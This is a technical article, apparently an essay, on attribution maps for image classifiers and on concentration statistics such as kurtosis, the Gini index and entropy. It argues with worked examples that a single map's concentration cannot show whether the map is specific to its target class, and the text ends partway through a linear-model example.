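# Concentration measures for feature attribution maps and their relation to class specificity

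## Attribution maps, and two questions to ask of them

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output of a trained model. For an image classifier, the map is usually a heatmap over the photograph, bright where the pixels contributed a lot and dark where they contributed little. The terms saliency map, relevance map and sensitivity map mostly mean the same thing. Researchers use these maps to check what evidence a network relies on. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used them to find that a network for telling doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. They traced the fault to the training photographs, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

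Researchers who compare methods for making such maps often report how concentrated the maps are, using a statistic such as kurtosis, the Gini index or entropy, and treat more concentrated maps as better. A concentrated map is easier to read, but that doesn't mean it is a map of the right class.

### From logits to probabilities

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class it knows. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that makes 1,000 numbers. These raw scores are the logits. They have no fixed scale and can be negative, so a further step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. With S_c for the logit of class c, the probability is

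P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network with only three classes gives dog a logit of 4, cat 3 and car 0. The softmax turns these into 72%, 27% and 1%. If the cat's logit now drops to 1 and nothing else changes, the dog's probability rises to 94%, although its logit is still 4.

This matters for attribution because a map can explain either the logit or the probability of the target class. A map of the dog's probability may mark pixels on the cat, since hiding the cat makes "dog" more probable. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for a related reason when they generated images typical of a class, because a procedure can maximise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits. The problem is worse with only two classes, because their probabilities add up to one. The gradient of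 one is then exactly the negative of the gradient of the other, so a map of absolute gradients is identical for both classes whatever the network has learned.

### How the main families of maps work

The simplest attribution map is a gradient. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the weight on each pixel shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the target logit with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes all of them. The map shows the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel.

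A high score therefore means that a small change in the pixel would change the logit a lot, which is not quite the same as the pixel having contributed to the logit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one variable: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit for the rise, even though it is the function's only input.

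Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a null value x′, which stands for the absence of the feature, to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the output under study, which Sundararajan and colleagues define as a number between 0 and 1. For images, the baseline x′ is usually all black. In the example above, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the factor in front, which is 2, gives x a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral to within 5%.

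*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy et al., 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass from the logit to the pixels. Computing the plain gradient zeroes the signal at every ReLU unit that was inactive for the image. Guided backpropagation also zeroes every negative signal. Suppose four ReLU units had inputs of 1, 2, −1 and −10 in the forward pass and receive signals of 0.4, −0.5, 1.1 and −0.1 from the layer above in the backward pass. The plain gradient passes on 0.4, −0.5, 0 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.

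Over many layers, this sets much of the map to zero. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the result has many more zero pixels than the gradient, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes fewer high-scoring pixels and a slightly sharper picture for one standard network. So the extra sharpness comes from a fixed rule about signs that is the same for every target class. Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

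Class activation maps stop short of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network consists of many channels, each of which responds to some pattern and records its response at every position of a coarse grid. In certain networks the logit is simply a weighted sum of the average responses, and adding up the channels' grids with the same weights gives a map for the class. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other architectures by computing a weight for each channel from the gradient:

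α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Here A^k is the grid of responses of channel k, Z is the number of positions in it, and y^c is the logit of class c. The final ReLU sets cells that count against the class to zero. For VGG and AlexNet, the grid is 14 by 14, so the map has 196 cells. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to recover fine detail.

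### Activation maps have no target class

The grid A^k is an activation map, which shows where one channel responds and doesn't depend on a choice of class. A "class activation map", despite its name, is an attribution map. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, explains that averaging the raw grids and laying the result over the photograph would be of little use, because the grids carry information about all classes. In Grad-CAM, the choice of class affects the map only through the weights α_k^c. Any difference between the maps of one photograph for "dog" and for "cat" therefore comes from mixing the same activation maps in different proportions.

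In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed which stimuli excite individual channels. Separately, they covered parts of the image and observed how the classifier's output changed, which yields an attribution map without any gradient. Guided backpropagation can be used for both purposes. It produces an attribution map when it starts from a logit. Springenberg and colleagues also started it from single channels in the middle of their network, and the resulting picture can't be class-specific, however crisp it looks, because it has no target class.

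### A dog on the left, a cat on the right

In an example photograph, a dog is on the left and a cat is on the right, and a network gives both classes a high logit. An attribution method produces two maps, one with "dog" as the target class and one with "cat". Four kinds of result are possible.

| Kind of map | Target "dog" | Target "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated and specific | Nearly the whole score on the dog's muzzle | Nearly the whole score on the cat's ears |
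| Concentrated and class-agnostic | Nearly the whole score on the dog's muzzle | Nearly the whole score on the dog's muzzle |
| Spread and specific | Low, even scores over the left half, dog and grass alike | Low, even scores over the right half |
| Spread and class-agnostic | Faint scores along every edge in the photograph | The same faint scores |

The first question is whether a map is concentrated, meaning how much of its total score sits in a few cells. Kurtosis, the Gini index and entropy are different ways to measure this, and each needs only one map. The second question is whether the map is specific to its target class, meaning how much it changes, and whether it moves to the right evidence, when the target class changes and the image stays the same. Answering this takes at least two maps and some knowledge of where the evidence is. Change alone is not enough, because a method that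 marked the cat for "dog" and the dog for "cat" would produce completely different maps that were both wrong.

In the table, the first two kinds of map are identical for the target "dog", so someone who sees only that map cannot tell which of the two kinds it is.

Selvaraju and colleagues open their paper with a photograph much like this one, of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Guided backpropagation gave finely detailed maps that were nearly the same for both animals, while the coarse Grad-CAM map for the cat covered the cat and left out the dog. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) compares maps from seven methods for several target classes of one image, and most of the methods other than Grad-CAM produced maps that hardly changed between classes. These single images, chosen as illustrations, show that detailed, class-agnostic maps occur. Measuring how often they occur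 requires tests on images where the right evidence for each class is known.

### Words with more than one meaning

The literature uses its terms inconsistently, and sometimes a single paper uses one term in two ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, propose a method that scores the frequency components of an image instead of its pixels, and measure what they call intra-class concentration. For each image, they mark the features that score above that image's mean. They then count the marks at each coordinate over all images of a class and compute the kurtosis of these totals. This kurtosis indicates whether high scores fall on the same coordinates across images.

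That property is positional consistency, and maps can have it without being concentrated, or be concentrated without having it. If the dog is in a different place in each of fifty photographs and every map puts its whole score on the muzzle, each map is highly concentrated, but the totals are spread across the frame. If every map instead spreads its score evenly over the middle half of the frame, the totals are highest in the middle even though no single map is concentrated. From here on, "concentration" refers to a single map.

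"Specificity" also has two meanings. Liu and colleagues count class-exclusive features, which score high in only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The count compares many images of different classes rather than changing the target for a fixed image. A method could follow the target perfectly in the photograph of the dog and the cat and still have no class-exclusive pixels, because objects of every class appear all over the frame in different images. Below, "class specificity" always means the response to a change of target.

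"Baseline" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. It can mean a rival method in a comparison or the value that stands for an absent feature, and Liu and colleagues use it for both. It can also mean a uniform, random, shuffled or centred map whose score shows whether a given kurtosis is high or low. Plainer terms for these three meanings are "rival method", "null value" and "comparison map".

The choice of null value affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues want an input that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For images they recommend black, though they grant that an image of pure noise would also qualify. With black, the factor x_i − x′_i in their formula is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel scores zero even if the network relied on the blackness of a cat. Liu and colleagues object that no pixel value is truly neutral, whereas the power of a frequency component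 can go to zero. This difference seems smaller than they suggest, because setting a pixel to zero also removes one term from a sum of independent terms, and in both cases the network still receives a full-sized image, possibly unlike anything in its training data.

### Faithfulness and removal tests

A map can be concentrated or specific without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map's scores match what the network relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it by covering patches of 2,510 images, recording how much the class score changed, and comparing these changes with each method's map. The rank correlation was higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) than for guided backpropagation (0.168), but neither was close to 1, which would be perfect agreement.

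The more usual check is a removal test. In the deletion version, the researcher replaces the highest-scoring cells with a null value, a few at a time, and tracks the output for the target class, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. In the insertion version, the researcher starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring cells first, and the output of a faithful map's target class should rise quickly. Removing the lowest-scoring cells first produces the same series of images as insertion, in reverse order. Liu and colleagues combine the two removal orders by taking the area under the curve of lost confidence when the highest-scoring features go first and subtracting the area when the lowest-scoring go first. A random ranking scores near zero because its two curves are alike on average.

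A well-known weakness of removal tests is that they produce unnatural images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may fall merely because the network was not trained on images full of blacked-out pixels. One response is to retrain the network after each round of removal, but Nielsen and colleagues observe that the retrained network may then learn from the artificial edges that removal created, and that the test evaluates a method over a whole dataset rather than a single map. They also report a check by Tomsett and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Results varied widely from image to image and depended on whether the mean colour or random values replaced the pixels. Results from the two orders of removal also correlated poorly with each other. Although the check covers only one dataset, it is reason enough not to treat a removal score as the truth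 about a map.

A good removal score also doesn't show that a map is class-specific. Suppose an image contains a dog and a cat, and a method puts the whole score on the dog's muzzle whichever animal is the target. Deleting the muzzle sharply lowers the "dog" logit, so the map passes the test. The same map would fail for "cat", but a researcher who tests only the network's top class, "dog", will miss that failure.

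## What kurtosis, the Gini index and entropy compute

The usual concentration statistics treat the scores of one finished map as a plain list of numbers and reduce it to a single value. They don't run the network, whereas a removal test has to run it again for every altered image.

In the formulas below, a map has N cells with scores a_1 to a_N, and m is their mean. Most of the formulas need scores of zero or more, so researchers usually take absolute values first. A cell that counts strongly against the class "dog" then adds as much to the concentration as one that counts equally strongly in favour.

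### The formulas

Kurtosis divides the mean fourth power of the cells' distances from m by the square of their mean squared distance, which is the variance:

K = (1/N) Σ_i (a_i − m)⁴ / [(1/N) Σ_i (a_i − m)²]²

Because deviations from the mean are raised to the fourth power, a few cells with extreme scores can dominate the kurtosis. A cell three units from the mean adds 81 times as much to the numerator as a cell one unit away. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is K − 3. Some software labels the excess "kurtosis", so two papers can report values that differ by 3 for the same map. Kurtosis is undefined for a perfectly even map, where all cells have the same score, because the variance is zero.

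Kurtosis can also be computed for maps with negative scores, and the result depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values first. A map of 49 cells with five at 1, five at −1 and the rest at zero has a kurtosis of 4.90 with the original scores and 3.16 with their absolute values.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures the inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, write it for scores in order from the lowest, a_(1), to the highest, a_(N):

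G = 1 − 2 Σ_k [a_(k) / Σ_j a_j] × (N − k + ½)/N

The Gini index weights each cell's share of the total by rank, from close to 1 for the lowest cell to close to 0 for the highest, and subtracts twice the weighted sum from 1. Any score in the low-ranking cells therefore lowers the index. For the list 0, 1, 3, 5 the index is 0.47. It is 0 when all cells are equal and 1 − 1/N when one of N cells holds everything, so the maximum for a 49-cell map is 0.98.

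Shannon entropy starts from each cell's share of the total, s_i = |a_i| / Σ_j |a_j|:

H = − Σ_i s_i ln s_i

Entropy H, computed with the natural logarithm, is measured in nats. It is 0 when one cell holds the whole score and ln N when all N cells hold the same amount, so a low value means a concentrated map. The number e^H is easier to picture because it is the number of equally bright cells that would give the same entropy if all others were dark.

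The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the scores with the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = [√N − Σ_i a_i / √(Σ_i a_i²)] / (√N − 1)

It runs from 0 for an even map to 1 for a single bright cell. Two cruder measures are the share of the total held by the k highest cells and the ratio of the maximum to the mean:

T_k = (sum of the k highest scores) / Σ_i a_i

R = max_i a_i / m

T_k requires choosing k, and it doesn't change when score shifts among the top k cells. R depends heavily on one cell, so a single noisy pixel can double it.

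### Two opposite maps with the same kurtosis

The table compares three maps of 7 by 7 cells, which are small enough to check by hand. Each cell is either on (1) or off (0). The first map has one cell on, the second has five, and the third has 44 because it is the second map with on and off swapped.

| Measure | 1 cell on | 5 cells on | 44 cells on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 47.02 | 7.91 | 7.91 |
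| Excess kurtosis | 44.02 | 4.91 | 4.91 |
| Gini index | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0 | 1.61 | 3.78 |
| Hoyer measure | 1 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Share of the top 5 cells | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Maximum divided by mean | 49 | 9.80 | 1.11 |

The five-cell map is concentrated in the ordinary sense of the word, and the 44-cell map is not. Every measure except kurtosis separates them clearly. The 44-cell map's entropy is close to ln 49 = 3.89, the maximum for 49 cells, but its kurtosis is identical to the five-cell map's.

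The reason is a short derivation. Let p be the fraction of cells that are on, so the mean is p. A fraction p of the cells lies at a distance 1 − p from the mean, and a fraction 1 − p lies at a distance p. The variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the mean fourth power is

p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]

Dividing the second by the square of the first gives

K = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

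Swapping p and 1 − p leaves kurtosis unchanged. Its minimum is 1, reached when half the cells are on. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* gives the same minimum as an excess kurtosis of −2, for two equally likely values. If the number of "on" cells in a method's maps grew steadily from five to 44, their kurtosis would fall from 7.91 to about 1 and then rise back to 7.91.

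Real attribution maps are rarely two-valued, and many have a lot of dim cells and a few bright ones. For such maps, kurtosis and the Gini index often rise and fall together. They can diverge for maps that are bright almost everywhere. For example, a Grad-CAM map of an animal that fills the frame could be bright except for a few dim cells in the corners.

The formula also shows how strongly kurtosis depends on the number of cells. For a single bright cell, p = 1/N, and

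K = N − 2 + 1/(N − 1)

which is the highest kurtosis that N values can have. That makes 47 for a 7 by 7 map, 194 for the 14 by 14 grid of Grad-CAM on VGG, and about 50,174 for a map of 224 by 224 pixels. The Gini index of the same three maps goes from 0.98 to 0.99998. A kurtosis of 150 is thus near the ceiling for one method and a tiny fraction of it for another.

### Tails and peaks

In signal processing, a sparse signal is one in which a few coefficients hold most of the energy, and engineers rely on sparsity to compress signals, remove noise and separate mixed sources. Hurley and Rickard include kurtosis among fifteen measures of sparsity commonly used in the field, and describe it as a measure of how peaked a distribution is. Attribution researchers adopted kurtosis with this interpretation, which statisticians have since rejected.

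Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis has a clear interpretation only in terms of tails. A high value means that a sample has outliers, or that a distribution tends to produce them. He says it carries almost no information about the shape of the peak, although generations of textbooks linked the two after Karl Pearson named the statistic in 1905. William Gosset, who published as "Student", had already written in 1927 that curves with a kurtosis above 3 have longer tails than the normal curve (quoted in Vidmar and Vratanar).

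For an attribution map, the tails are the cells whose scores lie many standard deviations from the map's mean. When these are a few high-scoring cells on a map of low scores, high kurtosis coincides with concentration, which is presumably why kurtosis has worked well enough as a measure of sparsity. But outliers can also be low scores. In the 44-cell map, the outliers are the five dark cells, which lie exactly as many standard deviations from the mean as the five bright cells in the opposite map.

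### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Hurley and Rickard set out how a measure of sparsity ought to behave when the scores change in certain simple ways. Four of their criteria go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's work on unequal wealth, which accounts for some of the names. For a measure that rises with sparsity, they require the following:

- Robin Hood: moving score from a higher cell to a lower one, without reversing their order, lowers the measure.
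- Scaling: multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising tide: adding the same positive amount to every cell lowers the measure, unless all cells were equal to begin with.
- Cloning: putting an identical copy of the list beside the original changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once one cell is large enough, making it larger still raises the measure.
- Babies: adding cells with a score of zero raises the measure.

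Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer measure fails only cloning, which Hurley and Rickard admit is a debatable requirement. If every map has the same number of cells, both measures meet all the criteria that still apply.

Their version of kurtosis differs from the one that statisticians use. It doesn't subtract the mean, and it uses sums in place of averages:

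κ₄ = Σ_i a_i⁴ / (Σ_i a_i²)²

κ₄ meets the scaling, rising tide and Bill Gates criteria and fails the other three. In one published counterexample for Robin Hood, moving 0.01 from the middle cell to the lowest changes the list 0.3, 1, 2 to 0.31, 0.99, 2. This makes the list slightly more equal, yet κ₄ rises from 0.656 to 0.659. The transfer reduces the sum of squares, so the unchanged top cell accounts for a larger share of that sum.

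Most software computes the centred formula, which gives different results. The table compares it with three of Hurley and Rickard's measures. The last two columns follow from the formulas above, with the sign of entropy reversed so that a higher value means a more concentrated map.

| Criterion | Gini | Hoyer | Uncentred kurtosis | Centred kurtosis | Entropy, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
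| Robin Hood | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Scaling | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rising tide | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Cloning | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Bill Gates | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Babies | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Centred kurtosis fails the Robin Hood criterion on Hurley and Rickard's test lists, rising from 1.57 to 1.85 when 0, 1, 3, 5 becomes 0, 2, 3, 4. It fails the babies criterion because extra dark cells can make the existing dark cells less unusual. Adding 39 dark cells to the map with 44 cells on leaves half the cells on, and kurtosis drops from 7.91 to 1. Kurtosis meets the Bill Gates criterion except when all the other cells are equal, because it is then already at its maximum and can't rise.

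Centred kurtosis passes the cloning test because it uses averages. If κ₄ used averages too, it would pass both cloning and babies and fail only Robin Hood. It would also distinguish the two opposite maps, with values of 9.80 for the five-cell map and 1.11 for the 44-cell map. Subtracting the mean therefore makes these maps look alike under centred kurtosis, and it also causes centred kurtosis to fail rising tide.

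That failure matters for noisy maps. Suppose a method adds the same background score to every cell of the five-cell map, so that the five cells score 2 and the other 44 score 1. The five cells' share of the total score falls from 100% to 19%. The Gini index falls from 0.90 to 0.08 and the entropy rises from 1.61 to 3.86, close to its maximum, but kurtosis stays at 7.91.

The same example shows a weakness of the Gini index. Plotting software often rescales a map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This would remove the haze and return the Gini index to 0.90, but leave kurtosis unchanged. A Gini value therefore means little unless the paper reports whether it was computed before or after this rescaling.

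Cloning matters whenever maps differ in size. Copying each cell of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map into a block of 256 pixels enlarges the map to 224 by 224 pixels without changing the picture. If the map has one bright cell, the Gini index stays at 0.995 and centred kurtosis at 194, but the Hoyer measure falls from 1 to 0.93, κ₄ falls from 1 to 0.004, and entropy rises from 0 to 5.55 nats. Real software interpolates between cells when it enlarges a map, which changes all of these values somewhat.

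Hurley and Rickard's assessment of entropy needs correcting before anyone applies it to attribution maps. Their table lists the standard Shannon measure as failing all six criteria, including scaling, but their formula divides by the total first, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result. They also define the measure so that it rises as a signal becomes less sparse, which makes it fail tests it would pass with the opposite sign. They make a similar mistake with the ratio used in the Hoyer measure. They list the ratio as failing the rising tide criterion and Hoyer as passing it, though for a fixed number of cells the two always rise and fall together.

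Entropy, computed from shares of absolute scores and with its sign reversed, fails only the cloning and babies criteria. Subtracting the entropy H from ln N fixes both failures and gives what economists call the Theil index. Duplicating the list leaves this index unchanged, because ln N and H both grow by ln 2. Adding cells with a score of zero raises it, because N grows and H doesn't. The Theil index therefore passes all six criteria, as does the Gini index, the only one of Hurley and Rickard's fifteen measures to do so.

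They also ran two numerical experiments. In the first, they drew lists of zeros and ones and gradually raised the proportion of zeros. Kurtosis hardly changed until the lists were almost all zeros, then rose sharply, because κ₄ for such a list is one divided by the number of ones. Going from 40 ones to 20 raises it by 0.025, while going from two to one raises it by 0.5. In the second, they drew increasingly long lists from a single Poisson distribution and found that only kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini settled on a stable value. This result counts for less with κ₄, because the sums in its formula force it towards zero as a list grows, whatever distribution the scores come from.

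The six criteria describe the inequality of any list of numbers, whether incomes or pixels. They are good reasons to prefer the Gini index to kurtosis as a measure of concentration, but they have no bearing on whether a concentrated map is a better explanation.

### Shuffling the cells changes nothing

Before giving their six criteria, Hurley and Rickard state a more basic condition, that rearranging the scores must not change the result. They say all fifteen measures meet it trivially. Each formula either sums a quantity over all the cells or sorts the cells by score, and none uses the cells' coordinates. T_k and R also have this property.

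Kurtosis, the Gini index and entropy depend on the values in a map but not on their positions. This is reasonable for a signal whose coefficients have no natural layout, but in a heatmap it discards most of what a viewer looks at. Scattering the individual pixels of a dog's muzzle's heatmap over the photograph would not change any of the three measures.

Measures that do use position have to refer to neighbours or coordinates. One option is contiguity: keep the cells above some threshold and count the separate patches they form. Another is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring cells:

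TV = Σ |a_u − a_v|, over all pairs of cells u, v that share a side

A third is the spread around the centroid. With r_i for the position of cell i and s_i for its share of the score, the centroid is r̄ = Σ_i s_i r_i, and the spread is

D = √(Σ_i s_i |r_i − r̄|²)

Suppose the five bright cells of the 7 by 7 map form a cross in the middle. They make one patch, with a total variation of 12 and a spread of 0.89 cells. If the four outer cells move to the four positions two rows and two columns from the central cell, there are five patches, the total variation is 20, and the spread is 2.53 cells. The values for five cells in the earlier table are the same for both arrangements.

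These measures also have limitations. Contiguity depends on the threshold. Total variation, like kurtosis, gives a map and its opposite the same value, and it undercounts at the border. If the four outer cells were in the corners of the map, the total variation would be 12, the same as for the cross, because a corner cell has only two neighbours. The spread penalises a map that correctly marks two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph, and the centroid of that map lies in the background between them.

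Measures of concentration and compactness can rank attribution methods in opposite orders. Guided backpropagation tends to score better on the Gini index because its maps contain many zero pixels, while Grad-CAM tends to score better on contiguity and total variation because its maps consist of smooth blobs.

### How the measures entered attribution work

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020), Chalasani, Chen and colleagues applied the Gini index, which they took from Hurley and Rickard, to the absolute values of attribution scores. They wanted explanations short enough to be useful, such as a few clear reasons for a loan decision, and argued that features with little relevance should have negligible scores. They used the index to compare ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs.

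Chalasani and colleagues also noticed that the Gini index depends on the data. Most pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives these pixels a score of zero, so even an ordinary network's maps can have a high Gini index. The researchers therefore reported how much the index changed between networks on the same images, which is more informative than the index alone.

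Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) introduced entropy as a measure for feature attributions in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of the features' shares of the total absolute score, arguing that people can't process much information at once. They distinguish complexity from faithfulness, noting that an explanation with equal scores for all features would be complex even if it were faithful.

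An example from Bhatt and colleagues shows that averaging explanations can make them less concentrated. Two methods explain a model with two features and give the scores (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an entropy of zero. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, the highest possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues then designed ways of combining explanations so that the result never has a higher entropy than any of the originals. They also use low entropy to judge explanations, so methods designed to achieve it will naturally score well.

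*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposed two further measures. The simpler one counts the features with a non-zero score. Hurley and Rickard had already objected to such counts, because a tiny score counts as much as a large one and a little noise makes every score non-zero. The other, effective complexity, also uses the model's predictions. It holds the k highest-scoring features at their actual values, lets the others vary, and measures the expected error relative to the original prediction. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which this error stays below a chosen tolerance.

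Effective complexity depends on the order of the scores and on the model, but not on the size of the scores, so it isn't a measure of concentration in the sense used here. A nearly flat map and a steep one that rank the features in the same order have the same effective complexity.

The name "effective complexity" has since also been used for a different measure. Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations that Hedström, Weber and colleagues presented in 2023, credits the metric to Nguyen in its list on PyPI, the Python package index. But the list describes a count of the absolute scores above a threshold, which doesn't involve running the model. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, also uses this count. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, keeps the version that perturbs the input and includes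 the threshold count as a separate metric. A reader who sees "effective complexity" in a results table therefore has to check which measure it refers to.

The count also depends heavily on its threshold, a parameter that the Gini index and entropy don't have. Hurley and Rickard found that a threshold count of low-scoring cells passes only one of their criteria, "Babies", and doubling every score in a map can change the count. In the benchmark, metric parameters were tuned for each dataset, partly to avoid scores that failed to separate the explanation methods. The tuning was finished before the methods were ranked, which guards against favouring one of them, but it may still account for some of the separation between them.

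Quantus lists the Gini index as "Sparseness" and entropy as "Complexity". For the Gini index, it takes absolute values by default and credits Chalasani and colleagues. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, points out that a less complex explanation has a lower entropy and a higher Gini index. *BEExAI* (2024), another benchmark, rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1. Dividing by ln N would do this, but maps of different sizes still wouldn't be comparable. For the Grad-CAM map with one bright cell, the rescaled entropy would go from 0 to 0.51 when each cell becomes a block of 256 pixels.

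The Gini index is still used regularly. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for sets of pixels that act together, reports it as a measure of how comprehensible an explanation is, but wrongly says that the formula gives larger weights to larger scores. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use it to track how concentrated a method's weights are at each step between the null value and the image. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, also take a higher index to mean a more comprehensible map, but their experiments involved no human readers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly cautions that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people find complex.

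Quantus does not include kurtosis. The list of available metrics in its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* has three entries under "Complexity": the Gini index, entropy and effective complexity. Random Logit, a test that compares the map for one class with the map for another, is listed under "Randomisation".

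## Why the concentration of one map cannot show its class specificity

An attribution method can produce a map for each output class of a network from the same image. These maps form a table with a row for each target class and a column for each position in the image. A concentration measure uses only one row, so it cannot show class specificity, which requires comparing rows.

The table below compares two imaginary methods on a photograph of a dog (positions 1 and 2), a ball (3 and 4) and a cat (5 and 6). The fixed method gives the same map for every target. The shifting method moves the scores to the target object.

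| Method | Target class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Dog | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | Ball | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | Cat | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifting | Dog | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifting | Ball | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifting | Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

All six rows have a Gini index of 0.77, an entropy of 0.50 nats and a kurtosis of 3.73. A simple way to compare two rows is to divide each by its total, which gives shares s_i and t_i, and add up the smaller share at each position:

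O = Σ_i min(s_i, t_i)

The overlap O is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no scoring cell. It is 1 for every pair of maps from the fixed method and 0 for every pair from the shifting method.

### The same values in two arrangements

The example works for any list of scores that aren't all equal. Repeating the list in every row gives a method with no class specificity, because changing the target class doesn't change the map. Giving each class its own rearrangement of the list produces maps that differ between classes. Rearranging a map's cells doesn't change its concentration, so every row has the same concentration in both cases. A researcher therefore couldn't tell the two methods apart even if they knew the concentration of every row.

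The two methods produce identical maps for "dog", so measures that use position can't distinguish them either. A compact blob also has the same spread around its centroid whether it lies on the dog or on the cat. Eigen-CAM, a published method, produces the same map for every class of a given image because it never uses the target class.

If the maps for "dog" and "cat" have different Gini indices, they can't be the same map. But this is weak evidence of class specificity, because both maps could highlight the same muzzle and differ only by a little noise around it.

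### How much two spread-out maps must overlap

The shifting method can produce maps that don't overlap because each map uses only two of the six positions. Two maps that each used five positions would share at least four.

Let each of two maps cover a fraction f of the cells. Together they can't cover more than the whole image, so they must have at least f + f − 1 = 2f − 1 of it in common. As a share of either map's own area, this is

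(2f − 1)/f

for any f of at least one half.

| Cells covered by each map | Minimum share in common |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 89% |

A similar limit holds for maps with graded scores of zero or more. Let R be the ratio of the maximum to the mean, taking the larger value if the two maps differ. No cell then holds a share above R/N, so the larger shares at the N positions add up to at most R. All the shares in both maps add up to 2, which leaves at least 2 − R for the smaller ones:

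O ≥ 2 − R

For maps whose cells are either on or off, R is 1/f, and the limit becomes the earlier formula. The limit guarantees an overlap only when the brightest cell's score is less than twice the average.

Maps therefore need some concentration to be fully separated, but not much. If one map evenly covers the left half of the photograph and another the right half, they don't overlap, yet each has a Gini index of only 0.5 and the minimum kurtosis of 1. Concentration is also never sufficient for separation, because the fixed method can put its whole score in a single cell and still give the same map for every class.

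Kurtosis can't even show whether two maps could be completely separate, because it is the same for a 7 by 7 map with five cells on as for one with 44 on. Two five-cell maps can have no "on" cells in common, but two 44-cell maps must share at least 39.

Full separation is also a strict standard, because a spread-out map can fail it and still be class-specific in its highest scores. If every cell of the five-cell map gets an added background score of 1, and the five bright cells are on the dog in one version and on the cat in the other, the two versions overlap by 91%. Almost all of that overlap is background, and the brightest cells are always on the target. A researcher who measures only overlap would miss this class specificity.

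### Classes that share their evidence

A faithful method should mark the same region for both classes in some pairs. For example, a network might distinguish huskies from beagles mainly by their ears, so that the ears are evidence for one breed and against the other.

A small linear model illustrates this. Let e describe the ears, from −1 for drooping to 1 for pointed, and let d be 1 if the muzzle looks like a dog's. The logits are

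S_husky = 3e + 2d

S_beagle = −3e + 2d

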